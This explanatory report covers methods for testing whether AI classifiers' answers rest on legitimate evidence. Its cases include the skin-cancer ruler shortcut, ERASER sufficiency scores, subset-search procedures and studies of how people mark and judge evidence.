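# Comparing human and model judgments of sufficient evidence to test whether AI answers are well grounded

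## What would it mean for an answer to rest on legitimate grounds, and what is the check?

An AI model can give a correct answer for a reason that has little to do with why the answer is correct. It may have relied on a quirk of the test or a hint that somebody left in the question. People can't tell this from the answer alone, and a model that produces many such answers will fail once the quirk or hint is gone. One proposed check compares the model's judgment of a piece of evidence with people's judgment of it. Researchers find a part of the input that is enough to make the model give its answer, then ask people whether that part would be enough for them. A mismatch is a warning to the overseer, the person or group that must decide whether to trust the model's answer.

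### The ruler in the photograph

In January 2017, a group at Stanford University published an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into categories) for skin cancer. According to Stanford News' *Deep learning algorithm does as well as dermatologists in identifying skin cancer* (2017), the group trained it on nearly 130,000 images of skin disease and tested it against 21 board-certified dermatologists on more than 370 images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. The classifier matched the dermatologists, so it did well by the usual standard of accuracy on a test.

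The presence of a ruler in the picture seems to have influenced some of the program's verdicts. Roberto Novoa, a dermatologist and co-author of the study, told The Daily Beast later that year that dermatologists tend to measure a lesion with a ruler only when it worries them. Photographs with rulers therefore showed cancer more often than photographs without, and the program was more likely to call a lesion malignant if a ruler was in the picture. Novoa and others later wrote in a dermatology journal that the algorithm "appeared more likely to interpret images with rulers as malignant" (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018, *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions*). The blogger Alex (2023), in *AI and the ruler*, traced the much-repeated anecdote to that passage and quoted a retelling in which the ruler had become the single most influential thing the model looked for. The Stanford group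 reported only a tendency, which leaves open how many of the correct diagnoses depended on it.

A controlled experiment on a different, commercially approved classifier shows how large such an effect can be. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally added scale bars in the styles of six manufacturers to pictures of 130 moles, 107 of them benign and 23 melanomas. On the plain pictures, the classifier caught 87.0% of the melanomas and correctly cleared 87.9% of the benign moles. With the bars added, it caught as many melanomas as before, or slightly more, but four of the six bars cut the share of benign moles it cleared to 43.9% or less, and one of those four cut it to zero.

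The moles were the same in every set, so the bars caused the difference. A test on melanomas alone would not have revealed the problem. With the worst bar in the picture, the verdict "malignant" on a real melanoma was correct but nearly worthless, because every harmless mole got the same verdict.

It is less certain why the bars had this effect, because the classifier and its training images are proprietary. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, deliberately produced a similar bias. They took public skin images, removed the benign lesions that had surgical ink marks, duplicated the malignant ones that had them, and did much the same with rulers. A classifier trained on the resulting images showed the bias, so a skewed training set is at least sufficient to cause it. Ruler marks are common in public skin images. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) counts 3,445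 cases in ISIC 2019, a widely used collection.

In a more famous story of this kind, a neural network that was supposed to find tanks learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. The ruler story has named witnesses, but *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects decades of contradictory versions of the tank story and concludes that it probably never happened.

### Terms

An *evidence subset* is the part of an input that someone offers as the basis of an answer, such as the pixels that show the ruler or two sentences from a long article. It becomes a *rationale* when a person marks it, or a method extracts it from a model, as the support for a particular answer. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the supporting snippets, requires a rationale to be sufficient for the answer but allows it to leave out other evidence.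 For example, a hostile film review may contain five damning sentences, any one of which would be enough to support the answer that the review is negative.

A *shortcut* is a cue that yields the expected answer without the work the task was meant to require. The ruler is a good example because it is real evidence of cancer, since it shows that a dermatologist looked at the lesion and was worried. But the task was to judge the lesion, and a program that relies on the ruler repeats the dermatologist's suspicion as if it were a second opinion.

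An explanation is *faithful* if it names what actually drove the model's answer, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. Suppose a model's diagnosis of a mole depended on a ruler in the photo. An explanation that circles the mole's ragged border would be plausible to a dermatologist but not faithful. A faithful explanation would circle the ruler, even though that looks absurd. DeYoung and colleagues warn that agreement between a model's rationale and a human one shows only that the model's rationale is plausible. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) add in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* that methods that bend their output toward what people expect to see can mislead users into thinking that a model behaves as intended. The check therefore needs explanations that haven't been adjusted to look sensible to people.

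*Legitimate grounds* are evidence that bears on whether the answer is true, as opposed to a cue that merely correlates with its truth in one dataset or gives the answer away. Researchers disagree about how to tell which evidence qualifies, and they use at least two standards. One standard counts grounds as legitimate if a competent person would accept them, and another if they stay predictive when the setting changes.

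The ruler fails both tests, at least once the classifier moves to a clinic that measures every mole. Other cues pass one test and fail the other. Carter and colleagues found that the pixels sufficient for one classifier to recognise a giant panda included bamboo. No zoologist would accept bamboo as proof of a panda, but it may still predict pandas in many collections of photographs. Skin images are harder to judge. *CAMEO* (2026) cites experiments by Bissoto and colleagues in which classifiers stayed accurate after the experimenters removed the lesion from the picture, and attributes this to rulers, ink, hair and the borders of the frame. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei cite the same group's work for a more favourable possibility, that the networks use information in the surrounding skin. If they do, that information could stay predictive across clinics even if a dermatologist who had never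 learned to look there rejected it.

Both standards are incomplete, because they don't specify which "competent person" or which change of setting is meant. The ruler, for example, would still be predictive in any clinic where doctors have the same habit. Asking people about an evidence subset applies the first standard, but most of the practical worry about shortcuts concerns the second, so anyone who uses the check assumes that the two usually agree.

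### The check in four steps

1. Find an evidence subset that is enough for the model. Hide everything else in the input and confirm that the model still gives the same answer with about the same confidence.
2. Show that subset to people, without the rest.
3. Ask them whether it settles the question.
4. Compare the two results.

Carter and colleagues suggest that the first step in the skin-cancer case is to check whether the pixels showing the ruler are enough for the classifier to give the same result. If they are, the check has revealed the fault. To find such pixels, their procedure replaces parts of the image with a neutral value, starting with those that affect the model's confidence least, until it reaches a small set that still keeps that confidence above a chosen threshold.

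Hiding the rest of the input is just as important in the second step. Someone who can see the whole photograph will judge the mole from all of it, and may then approve whatever the method has highlighted because the diagnosis looks right. In the third step, researchers can ask people directly whether the subset is enough, or test whether they can answer from it alone.

An early experiment shows the idea working under easy conditions. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* recounts that Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. After seeing explanations of its outputs, almost all of the subjects identified the flaw, and their trust in the classifier dropped substantially. The conditions were easy because the experimenters had planted the cue, and anyone can see and name snow. The experiment also differs from the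 four steps in an important way, since the subjects judged explanations and did not try to classify animals from fragments.

The comparison in the fourth step has four possible outcomes.

| | **Enough for people** | **Not enough for people** |
|---|---|---|
| **Enough for the model** | The answer passes. Good grounds are available in the input, and the model can answer from them. | The warning case. The model may be using a shortcut, or a sound signal that people cannot see. |
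| **Not enough for the model** | The model does not answer from evidence that would satisfy a person. It may need more context, or its answer may come from somewhere else. | The subset is probably the wrong one, or the evidence lies scattered over the whole input. |

The two cells in which people and the model disagree are *sufficiency gaps*. Carter and colleagues call the top-right gap *overinterpretation*, in which a classifier finds strong evidence for a category in image regions that contain nothing meaningful to a person. They point out that this is hard to detect with ordinary testing. A model that has merely memorised its training images does badly on new ones, but an overinterpreting model can do very well because the patterns it uses are also present in the test images.

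The current four steps can fill only the top row, because the first step looks for a subset that is enough for the model. To fill the bottom row, an overseer has to start with a rationale that people have marked and give the model only that. A classifier that could no longer recognise a melanoma from a clean crop of the lesion would belong in the bottom left. That result would be worth knowing, though the crop might also have removed skin that the classifier had good reason to use.

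A check of this kind can go wrong by flagging a well-grounded answer (a *false alarm*) or by passing a badly grounded one (a *miss*).

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

A classifier might correctly label a photograph of a melanoma as malignant when the photograph also shows a ruler beside the lesion. This raises four questions, each needing its own kind of evidence: whether the ruler is enough for a person to diagnose melanoma, whether it is enough for the model, whether the model used it, and whether it really supports the diagnosis.

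For a person, the ruler alone is plainly not sufficient evidence for the answer, and asking a few people would confirm this. We can test whether it is sufficient for the model by masking the lesion, leaving the ruler visible, and seeing what the model answers.

Even if the classifier still outputs "malignant" from the ruler alone, it may not have used the ruler when it was given the whole picture, because the lesion might have been enough too. The next step is to remove the ruler, keep everything else, and measure how far the model's confidence falls, which DeYoung and colleagues call comprehensiveness. A large fall is good evidence that the ruler mattered, but a small one is harder to interpret, because when a picture contains two sufficient cues, either can keep confidence high after the other is removed. DeYoung and colleagues present their measures as a first version and say that how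 best to measure faithfulness is still an open question.

Whether the ruler supports the diagnosis depends on facts about skin and clinics, which experiments on the model or its overseers can't establish. In the Stanford photographs, the ruler was associated with cancer because of how the dermatologists worked. Winkler and colleagues put the same bars on every mole in their pictures, so the bars carried no information about the diagnosis.

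The check measures the first two of these, but an overseer wants to know the last two. Inferring those from the first two requires two assumptions.

### The two assumptions

A subset of the input that is enough for the model's answer may not be what the model relied on, because one input can contain several such subsets and the search method affects which one is found. When Carter and colleagues ran two search procedures on the same collection of small photographs, the procedures selected pixels in different places. For one network, the pixels clustered along the bottom border, which Carter and colleagues traced to how the procedure broke ties. Neither procedure had made a mistake, since every subset was enough for the model at the chosen threshold. But an overseer who saw only one result and took it for the model's reason would have partly mistaken an effect of the search for a fact about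 the model.

Tools that highlight the "important" regions of an image without testing whether those regions suffice are more prone to error. *CAMEO* reports that one popular tool, GradCAM++, consistently highlights a measuring ruler in the corner of images from another standard skin collection, and attributes this to the tool's strong response to sharp, high-contrast edges. The highlighting alone therefore can't show whether the model is using the ruler as a shortcut or the tool is just responding to the ruler's edges. Masking the lesion and rerunning the classifier would help to distinguish the two.

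Results are also specific to the model tested. One of Carter and colleagues' networks classified its own small subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second network of the same design, trained separately on the same data, reached only 25.8% on them. A clean result for one version of a classifier is therefore poor evidence about a later version.

*Human judgment tracks real support.* People must tend to accept evidence that bears on the answer and reject evidence that does not. A ruler is an easy case, and it makes the task look a little easier than it is. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei note that cropping surgical ink out of skin photographs reduces the bias it causes, but that an experienced dermatologist has to do the cropping, or important information may be lost. Anyone can see that ink is not a symptom, but knowing how much of the remaining skin matters takes training.

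The choice of people therefore determines what the check can detect. Laypeople asked whether a patch of skin is enough to diagnose melanoma may well say no every time, even when the patch is informative. Each "no" would count as a sufficiency gap, but none would be evidence about the classifier. A "no" to the patch can count as a warning only if the same people can make the diagnosis from the whole photograph.

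## How is it measured whether evidence is enough for a model?

To test whether part of the input is enough evidence for a model, researchers hide the rest, run the model again and measure how far its confidence in the original answer falls. This drop is easy to calculate, but it is harder to find the right part to keep and to hide the rest in a way that doesn't itself distort the model's output.

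In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) studied a model that classifies whether a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Given the premise "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street" and the hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street", the model predicted "contradiction" with a confidence of 0.977. Feng and colleagues then kept the premise but cut the hypothesis down to the word "dancing". The model still predicted "contradiction", with a confidence of 0.706, although the shortened hypothesis no longer mentions two men and the premise plainly supports it.

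### The two ERASER scores

The usual measures come from ERASER, the benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its original answer on the full input x, and let r be the evidence subset. Then:

- sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)
- comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

For "dancing", sufficiency is 0.977 − 0.706 = 0.271. The name is misleading, because a *low* ERASER sufficiency is good. Zero means the model is as confident on the subset as on the whole input, and a negative value means it is more confident. For comprehensiveness, high is good. If deleting "dancing" from the hypothesis lowered the model's confidence to 0.95 (an invented figure), comprehensiveness would be only 0.977 − 0.95 = 0.027.

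Many explanation methods give every word an importance score but don't set how many words belong in the subset. DeYoung and colleagues either keep as many top-scoring words as people marked on average in that dataset, or repeat the measurement for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens (words or pieces of words) and average the results. The average doesn't show how many tokens were needed for the evidence to be enough. It also depends on the cut-offs, which vary between papers. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50%.

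A percentage also means very different things across ERASER's seven datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Did a treatment raise, lower or not change an outcome in a clinical trial? | 4,761 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages | 3,583 |
| Movie Reviews | Is the review positive or negative? | 774 |
| FEVER | Does a source text support or refute a claim? | 327 |
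| MultiRC | Is this answer to a reading question true? | 303 |
| CoS-E | Multiple-choice common-sense questions | 28 |
| e-SNLI | Premise and hypothesis, as in the "dancing" example | 16 |

Five percent of an e-SNLI pair is about one word, while five percent of a trial report is more than 200.

DeYoung and colleagues also scored randomly chosen words, and their results show why a sufficiency score needs a baseline. On BoolQ, random words scored an almost perfect 0.005 (lower is better). The model was poor at that task, and it hardly mattered which words it was given. On e-SNLI, random words scored 0.487, and the best method they tried scored 0.389. The 0.389 is better evidence than the 0.005 that the chosen words matter to the model, because it improves on the random score for the same task.

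### Correcting for what the model answers with no evidence

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, turned the scale round so that higher is better, and kept it between 0 and 1:

Suff = 1 − max(0, p(full) − p(rationale))

Here p is again the probability of the original answer. "Dancing" scores 1 − 0.271 = 0.729. A "sufficiency" of 0.2 is fairly good under one convention and bad under the other, so readers have to check which one a paper uses.

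Carton and colleagues' main worry was a model that already leans towards its answer before it has seen anything. One of their classifiers looked for personal attacks in comments by Wikipedia editors. For the harmless comment "makes sense . have a good one ." people had marked no evidence, because there was no attack to mark. The empty rationale nevertheless had a Suff of 0.971, because the classifier answered "no attack" to a blank input too. Their correction measures this leaning first:

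- NullDiff = max(0, p(full) − p(empty))
- NormSuff = (Suff − Suff(empty)) / (1 − Suff(empty))
- NormComp = Comp / NullDiff

Comp is ERASER's comprehensiveness with negative values set to zero, and Carton and colleagues also clip both normalised scores to between 0 and 1.

Suppose, to use another invented figure, that the entailment model gave "contradiction" a probability of 0.6 when the hypothesis was blank. NullDiff is then 0.977 − 0.6 = 0.377, Suff(empty) is 0.623, and NormSuff is (0.729 − 0.623) / 0.377, or about 0.28. The full hypothesis adds 0.377 to the model's confidence, and "dancing" alone recovers 0.106 of that.

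| Measure | Value for "dancing" | Good when |
|---|---|---|
| ERASER sufficiency | 0.271 | low |
| Suff | 0.729 | high |
| NormSuff, if a blank hypothesis gives 0.6 | 0.28 | high |
| NormSuff, if a blank hypothesis gives 0.1 | 0.69 | high |
| ERASER comprehensiveness, if removing the word leaves 0.95 | 0.027 | high |
| NormComp, with 0.95 and a blank score of 0.6 | 0.07 | high |

The correction also has weaknesses. When the model is almost as confident on a blank input as on the full one, NullDiff is close to zero, and dividing by it turns tiny changes into large ones. Researchers must also decide what counts as blank. Carton and colleagues delete the words, whereas Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, use a sequence of zeros. In the "dancing" example, one could blank the premise as well, which might give a different baseline. Carton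 and colleagues also found that the normalised scores could keep changing during training long after accuracy had stabilised, and they advise caution when comparing scores across models. Researchers still use both normalised scores. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026), for example, applies them to models that classify human-rights cases.

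All these formulas assume a fixed list of possible answers. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes how to adapt them to free text. The language model writes again using only the selected source sentences, and a second model judges whether the new text supports the original sentence. The removal test works less well for free text, because a language model can fill a gap with plausible text based on its training data. If that data included a person's birthplace, deleting the source sentence that states it may not change the output.

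### Two searches for a small sufficient subset

Feng and colleagues arrived at "dancing" by *input reduction*, which works as follows:

1. For each remaining word, estimate how much the model's confidence in its original answer would fall without it.
2. Delete the word that matters least.
3. Run the model on what is left. If the answer is the same, return to step 1.
4. Stop at the last version that still gets the original answer.

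Testing every deletion separately is slow, so they estimated its effect from the gradient, which describes how the output responds to a tiny change in a word's numerical representation. They report that this picked the same words as the full test. They also followed several promising deletions at once, which left fewer words. On average, 1.5 words of the hypothesis remained, and about 2.3 words remained in each of two question-answering tasks. People did much worse than the models when given only the remaining words.

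In one of their examples, a passage said where two American football teams had trained, and the question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The procedure deleted "Broncos" first, after which nobody could tell which team the question meant. Four deletions later, the question was "Where did practice Super?", and the model's confidence in the start and end of its answer was 0.93 and 0.90, slightly higher than for the full question. Deleting "Where" cut these figures to 0.40 and 0.50, but the deletion stood because the answer stayed the same. Input reduction only keeps the answer fixed, so confidence can fall a long way. In a task with three possible answers, the model can keep its original answer with a confidence of just over a third.

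The second search requires the model's confidence to stay at or above a threshold that the user chooses first, such as 0.85. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) called its results *sufficient input subsets* in *What made you do this?*. The same four researchers later used this procedure to find overinterpretation in image classifiers.

1. Mask each remaining word or pixel in turn, and permanently mask the one whose loss lowers confidence least. Continue until nothing is left, and record the order.
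2. Start from the fully masked input and restore the features in reverse order, the last one masked first, until confidence reaches the threshold. The restored features are the first subset.
3. Mask that subset in the original input and search the remainder for another. Stop when the remainder no longer reaches the threshold.

The first step masks everything because confidence can dip below the threshold and then recover as more features are masked, so a search that stopped at the first dip could return far too many features. Removing any single feature from the finished subset would bring confidence below the threshold, but removing two at once might not, and ruling that out would take an impossibly long search. Even without that search, the number of model runs grows with the square of the number of features. For large photographs, Carter and colleagues therefore used gradients to mask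 many pixels at a time, which still guarantees that the subset is sufficient but may make it larger.

The threshold determines what people will eventually see. At 0.706, "Dancing" would just pass the 0.7 threshold that the 2018 paper used for handwritten digits but fail the 0.85 threshold it used for beer reviews. If the fully masked input already reaches the threshold, the procedure returns no subset. Carter and colleagues reason that such a decision is a kind of default, for which no particular part of the input is responsible. NullDiff deals with the same problem by rescaling instead of returning no subset.

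A weak search can make a model look as if it needed more evidence than it does. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compared several search methods using the same amount of computation, typically 1,000 passes through the model. LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to the effects of small edits, did worse on sufficiency than randomly guessing subsets in nine of ten comparisons. Only a search that started from several random subsets and improved each through small changes consistently did better than random guessing. So a high ERASER sufficiency score shows that the subset tested was not enough, but a better search might have found one that was.

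### Cut-down inputs are unlike the training data

The entailment model was trained on whole sentences, so a one-word hypothesis is *out of distribution*, meaning it is unlike the training data. Many researchers have worried that this mismatch, instead of the missing evidence, could cause a fall in confidence.

Hase and colleagues think the usual version of this worry is slightly off. They argue that, for a particular trained model, removing the words undoubtedly caused the fall, and that a model trained on such inputs would be a different model. They object instead to how people interpret the result. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but on inputs that training never covered, the output depends heavily on chance factors such as the random numbers that initialised the network. Hase and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to label single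 words as positive or negative. To test a word's importance, someone replaces it with a placeholder symbol. The test then compares the model's output for the word with its output for the placeholder, which was not in the training data.

The method used to hide words affects the result. Hase and colleagues removed the same random words in five ways and used the loss of accuracy to gauge how strange the altered text was to the model. Accuracy fell least when they inserted the placeholder symbol or blocked the network's attention to the hidden words. Replacing the words' numerical representations with zeros was up to 10.45 points worse. Filling the gaps with plausible words from another model produces the most natural-sounding text, but it was often more than 10 points worse, perhaps because the new words sometimes pointed to a different answer. The choice of method seems to matter less for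 some averages. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, kept only human-marked words in six datasets and got similar sufficiency scores whether they deleted or masked the rest.

Hase and colleagues propose making fragments familiar to models during training. They added a copy of every training example with its original label and 50 to 95% of its words hidden at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average but made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on cut-down inputs. It also changed sufficiency scores, far more on SNLI, the dataset behind the "dancing" example, than on the other datasets. The best randomly found subsets on SNLI had a sufficiency of −1.5 points in ordinary models, so they appeared to preserve all of the confidence, but 15.4 points in the retrained models. Much of the apparent sufficiency on SNLI had therefore come from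 the models' erratic behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

Feng and colleagues tried nearly the opposite, training the model to be as unsure as possible about the fragments that input reduction had left. Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed, and the average remnant grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words in one question-answering task but only from 1.50 to 2.20 in the entailment task. Whereas Hase and colleagues' training rewards a model for using whatever information a fragment holds, this training penalises confidence on all the fragments, including any that did hold information, so long remnants afterwards are partly a result of the training itself.

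Both remedies change the model, which is a problem for an overseer who has to judge one already in use. That model's score on a fragment shows how it behaves on the fragment, but is weak evidence of how it handles a whole input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an explanation that relies on masking as faithful only if the model saw masked text in training.

Another way around the problem is to train a new model on the evidence subsets alone. Carton and colleagues compared a language model trained and tested on full texts, one trained on full texts and tested on human rationales, and one trained and tested on rationales. Training on rationales improved accuracy on them in four of six datasets, and clearly on e-SNLI, so some of the accuracy lost there had come from the model's unfamiliarity with fragments. They also found that confidence and accuracy can diverge.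 On MultiRC, rationales had a Suff of 0.85 but gave higher accuracy than the full text. Carter and colleagues' image classifiers lost little accuracy when trained and tested on only 5% of the pixels of small photographs. Retraining can show that a fragment contains usable information, but not that the original model used that information.

### When the choice of evidence gives away the answer

Retraining can also introduce a subtler error. Some methods train two networks together. A selector sees the whole input and picks out the evidence, and a predictor sees only what the selector picked. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, limited one such method, L2X, to a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and the predictor named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time.

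No single pixel distinguishes a 3 from an 8. The selector had recognised the digit itself and encoded the answer in the pixel's position, which the predictor had learned to decode. A 28 by 28 pixel image has 784 positions, more than enough to signal ten digits. A person who saw the chosen pixel would rightly call it insufficient, but the sufficiency gap would come from the explanation method and would be no evidence that an ordinary classifier uses bad grounds.

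To detect the code, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on images in which a coin flip decided whether each pixel stayed visible. Because the visible positions were random, they carried no information about the label, and EVAL-X could learn only from what the pixels showed. When given the single pixels that L2X selected, EVAL-X was right 11.4% of the time, barely better than guessing. On chest X-rays with two possible diagnoses, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% under the same test. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) defines a selector as leaking if knowing that it made the selection changes the probability of the label beyond what the visible features already indicate.

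Jethani and colleagues warn that a model retrained on selected inputs can also learn such a code. This warning is relevant to the 5% pixel subsets. Carter and colleagues chose those pixels using the original network's predicted class rather than the true one, to avoid adding information about the right answer when the network was wrong. But when the predictions are mostly right, the arrangement of the remaining pixels could still carry information about the label, and a new classifier could learn from the arrangement as well as from the colours. The two searches described above carry less of this risk when researchers test their results on the original, unchanged model, because it has had no chance to learn a code.

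Hase and colleagues point out that EVAL-X has a drawback because it is a different model from the one being examined. It can show that a subset holds little real information, but the original model may respond to that subset differently.

### Spare evidence and missing links

Text can also contain two cues that are each sufficient, like the ruler and the lesion. In one of Carton and colleagues' examples, a comment contained two insults, but people had marked only one. The marked insult scored a perfect 1.0 on Suff but 0.001 on comprehensiveness, because the other insult was still there when the marked one was removed.

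The third step of the sufficient-input-subsets procedure helps here because it continues the search after finding one sufficient group of words. In one beer review, it found three groups, each enough on its own for the model to predict a high rating for aroma. However, the groups can't overlap, so the procedure can miss some. For example, if words A and B together would be enough, and so would A and C, the procedure may find and mask A and B first. It then can't find the second combination, because A is masked and C alone isn't enough.

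A sufficient subset can also leave out the feature that decided which evidence counted. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a patient with chest pain. A blood test for troponin, a marker of heart injury, determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the better guide to the patient's risk. A selector trained jointly with the predictor can use the test result to choose the right image, then pass on the image without the test. In artificial datasets built this way, three such methods included the deciding feature only 24 to 62% of the time. A version whose predictor was trained on random subsets of features always included it.

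The reverse problem is padding a rationale with unnecessary words, since even a rationale that consists of the whole text scores well on both measures. To detect padding, Carton and colleagues drew *fidelity curves*. They deleted a random 5% of the rationale's words, then 10%, and so on up to 100%, repeated this several times, and plotted how fast the two normalised scores fell.

| | **NormComp falls fast** | **NormComp falls slowly** |
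|---|---|---|
| **NormSuff falls fast** | Brief: most words carry weight on their own | Interdependent: the words work only together |
| **NormSuff falls slowly** | Redundant: several words make the same point | Padded: many words are irrelevant |

On this reading, the rationales for film reviews and personal attacks were redundant, while those for MultiRC, whose questions require evidence from several sentences, were interdependent. The table is only a rough guide, because both curves fell fast for FEVER's rationales, which should mean they were brief, yet Carton and colleagues describe them as irrelevant.

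The words outside the subset also affect the score. In a film review cited by Kamp and colleagues, a model was more confident of a positive verdict when it saw only the marked words (the rationale), "the greatest family-oriented", than when it saw the full sentence, because the rest of the sentence pushed it toward a negative verdict. They conclude that sufficiency measures the influence of the context at least as much as the quality of the rationale. In their experiments, a good sufficiency score did not predict whether a model would improve when taught to attend to the rationales.

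### Which score to trust when they disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The comment with two insults suggests how this can happen. One insult alone is enough for the classifier but not needed. If both insults depended on the word "you", the classifier would need that word, but the word alone would not be enough. The two scores test different claims about the model, so neither is mistaken. Shanklin and colleagues argue that people must justify their choice of score by the explanation's purpose.

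Some methods select rationales with one score and report the other, which is a fairer test than using the same score for both. Chrysostomou and Aletras let the length of the rationale, and the method that produces it, vary from one text to the next, and pick the version that changes the model's output most when removed. Their rationales scored better on comprehensiveness in all four datasets, but that is close to what the selection optimised. They were also significantly more sufficient than those of fixed methods in 18 of 24 comparisons, which is more informative because the selection did not use sufficiency. Differences in how much information remains can still distort these comparisons, so *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adjusts the scores for the amount that each method is expected to remove.

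For the check, sufficiency is the right score for choosing what to show people, because they will see the same fragment as the model.

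## How do people judge whether evidence is enough?

Researchers can test whether a fragment is enough for people by asking them to mark the evidence they would use, answer the question from the fragment alone, or say whether the fragment is enough. These methods measure different things, and people's outside knowledge distorts each one differently.

*Knowing What's Missing* (Jain and Garimella, 2025) discusses a passage that shows how people's responses can depend on what they are asked to do. The question is what teachers are at high risk for. The passage originally gave the answer, occupational burnout, but that sentence was removed for the FaithEval benchmark. The remaining text says that teachers face several occupational hazards, including stress. Someone asked to mark the evidence would probably mark the words about stress. Someone asked for an answer might write "burnout" from general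 knowledge and be scored as correct. Someone asked whether the passage is enough might say yes, because stress is a reasonable answer, or no, because the passage doesn't say which risk is high.

| What people do | What it measures | How outside knowledge gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the evidence | Which words they consider relevant | They mark words that support the answer only for someone who knows the missing facts |
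| Answer from the evidence alone | Whether they can get the answer right | They guess or remember the answer |
| Say whether the evidence is enough | Whether it meets their own standard of proof | They fill a gap without noticing it |

### Marking the evidence

People made ERASER's human rationales by marking words in a text. The marks show relevance more directly than sufficiency, because nobody had to check that the marked words would be enough without the rest of the text.

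How much text people mark as evidence depends heavily on their instructions. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (2021) collects instructions from earlier datasets, some for marking enough text to be convincing and others for marking every relevant word. In ERASER's film reviews, the original annotators marked about 7% of the text in the validation set. When DeYoung and colleagues asked for all the evidence in 50 reviews, annotators marked 19% of the text.

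Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, tested different wordings of annotation instructions on 100 sentences from film reviews and 100 common-sense questions. They told crowd workers the right answer and asked them to mark the important words. Workers marked 21% of the words in a review sentence when told to mark each word whose removal would lower their confidence, and 45% when shown sample annotations that covered whole phrases. The removal instruction also produced the best agreement on film reviews, but its advantage was less clear on common-sense questions. However, it measures comprehensiveness rather than sufficiency. If a text contains two insults that are each enough alone, a worker who follows the instruction literally could mark neither, because removing one leaves the other.

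Some workers made little effort. Chiang and Lee warned that they would reject any annotation with no marked words, but when they admitted workers with approval rates just above 80%, about 17% of the annotations for common-sense questions were still empty. Requiring a rate above 95% cut this to about 1.7%, though some of the remaining workers marked only the first word, or words apparently at random.

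Common-sense questions also show how outside knowledge affects marking. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) describes a question whose answer depends on a forest having more leaves than a field. No word in the question establishes that fact, so the marked words are enough only for a reader who already knows it. The researchers therefore avoided the term "evidence" in their instructions for such questions.

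People may also be wrong about what convinced them. *Stranger than Fiction*, an article on confabulation, argues that people often can't identify the causes of their choices by introspection and give ill-grounded explanations without realising it. Marks are therefore better evidence of what people would defend as a reason than of what persuaded them.

### How far annotators agree

DeYoung and colleagues measured agreement on the marked words with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

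κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

| Dataset | κ | Documents | Who was compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.854 | 24 | ERASER team and existing marks |
| e-SNLI | 0.743 | 9,807 | Each of three annotators and their majority |
| MultiRC | 0.728 | 99 | ERASER team and existing marks |
| Movie Reviews | 0.712 | 96 | Each of two annotators and their majority |
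| CoS-E | 0.619 | 100 | ERASER team and existing marks |
| BoolQ | 0.618 | 199 | Each of three annotators and their majority |

These agreement figures are fairly high, but the highest comes from only 24 documents. In the three datasets that use a majority vote, each annotator's own marks count towards that majority, which raises the agreement. Evidence Inference has no figure because only one medical professional marked each article.

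Kappa here also measures agreement about where the evidence is, which is different from agreement about whether it is enough. If two readers of a negative review each marked a different damning sentence, their kappa would be low even if both thought that either sentence alone was enough.

### Answering from the evidence alone

*PALRACE* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the words people marked in a passage were enough to answer a question about it. The 179 participants, all students in China, read English passages of roughly 120 to 460 words and marked up to five words that would help to answer a question. At least a week later, they saw the question again with four possible answers and the passage with every letter of the unmarked words replaced by z. Participants earned a bonus for correct answers, so they had a reason to mark useful words. A separate group answered from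 the full passages.

| Question type | Correct from full passage | Correct from up to five words |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | 78.7% | 79.0% |
| Inference | 71.2% | 72.4% |
| Cause | 80.0% | 76.3% |
| Theme | 79.8% | 70.5% |
| Title | 77.8% | 67.3% |
| Purpose | 78.8% | 65.0% |

Zou and colleagues conclude that the marked words were sufficient. The results support this for questions about facts and inferences, but accuracy fell by 9 to 14 points on questions about the passage as a whole. Outside knowledge could also have raised the scores. Each participant had marked half of the items and might have remembered the passages. Two graduate students had removed questions that were easy to guess, but Zou and colleagues report no score for people who saw none of the words, so it is hard to tell how much the five words added.

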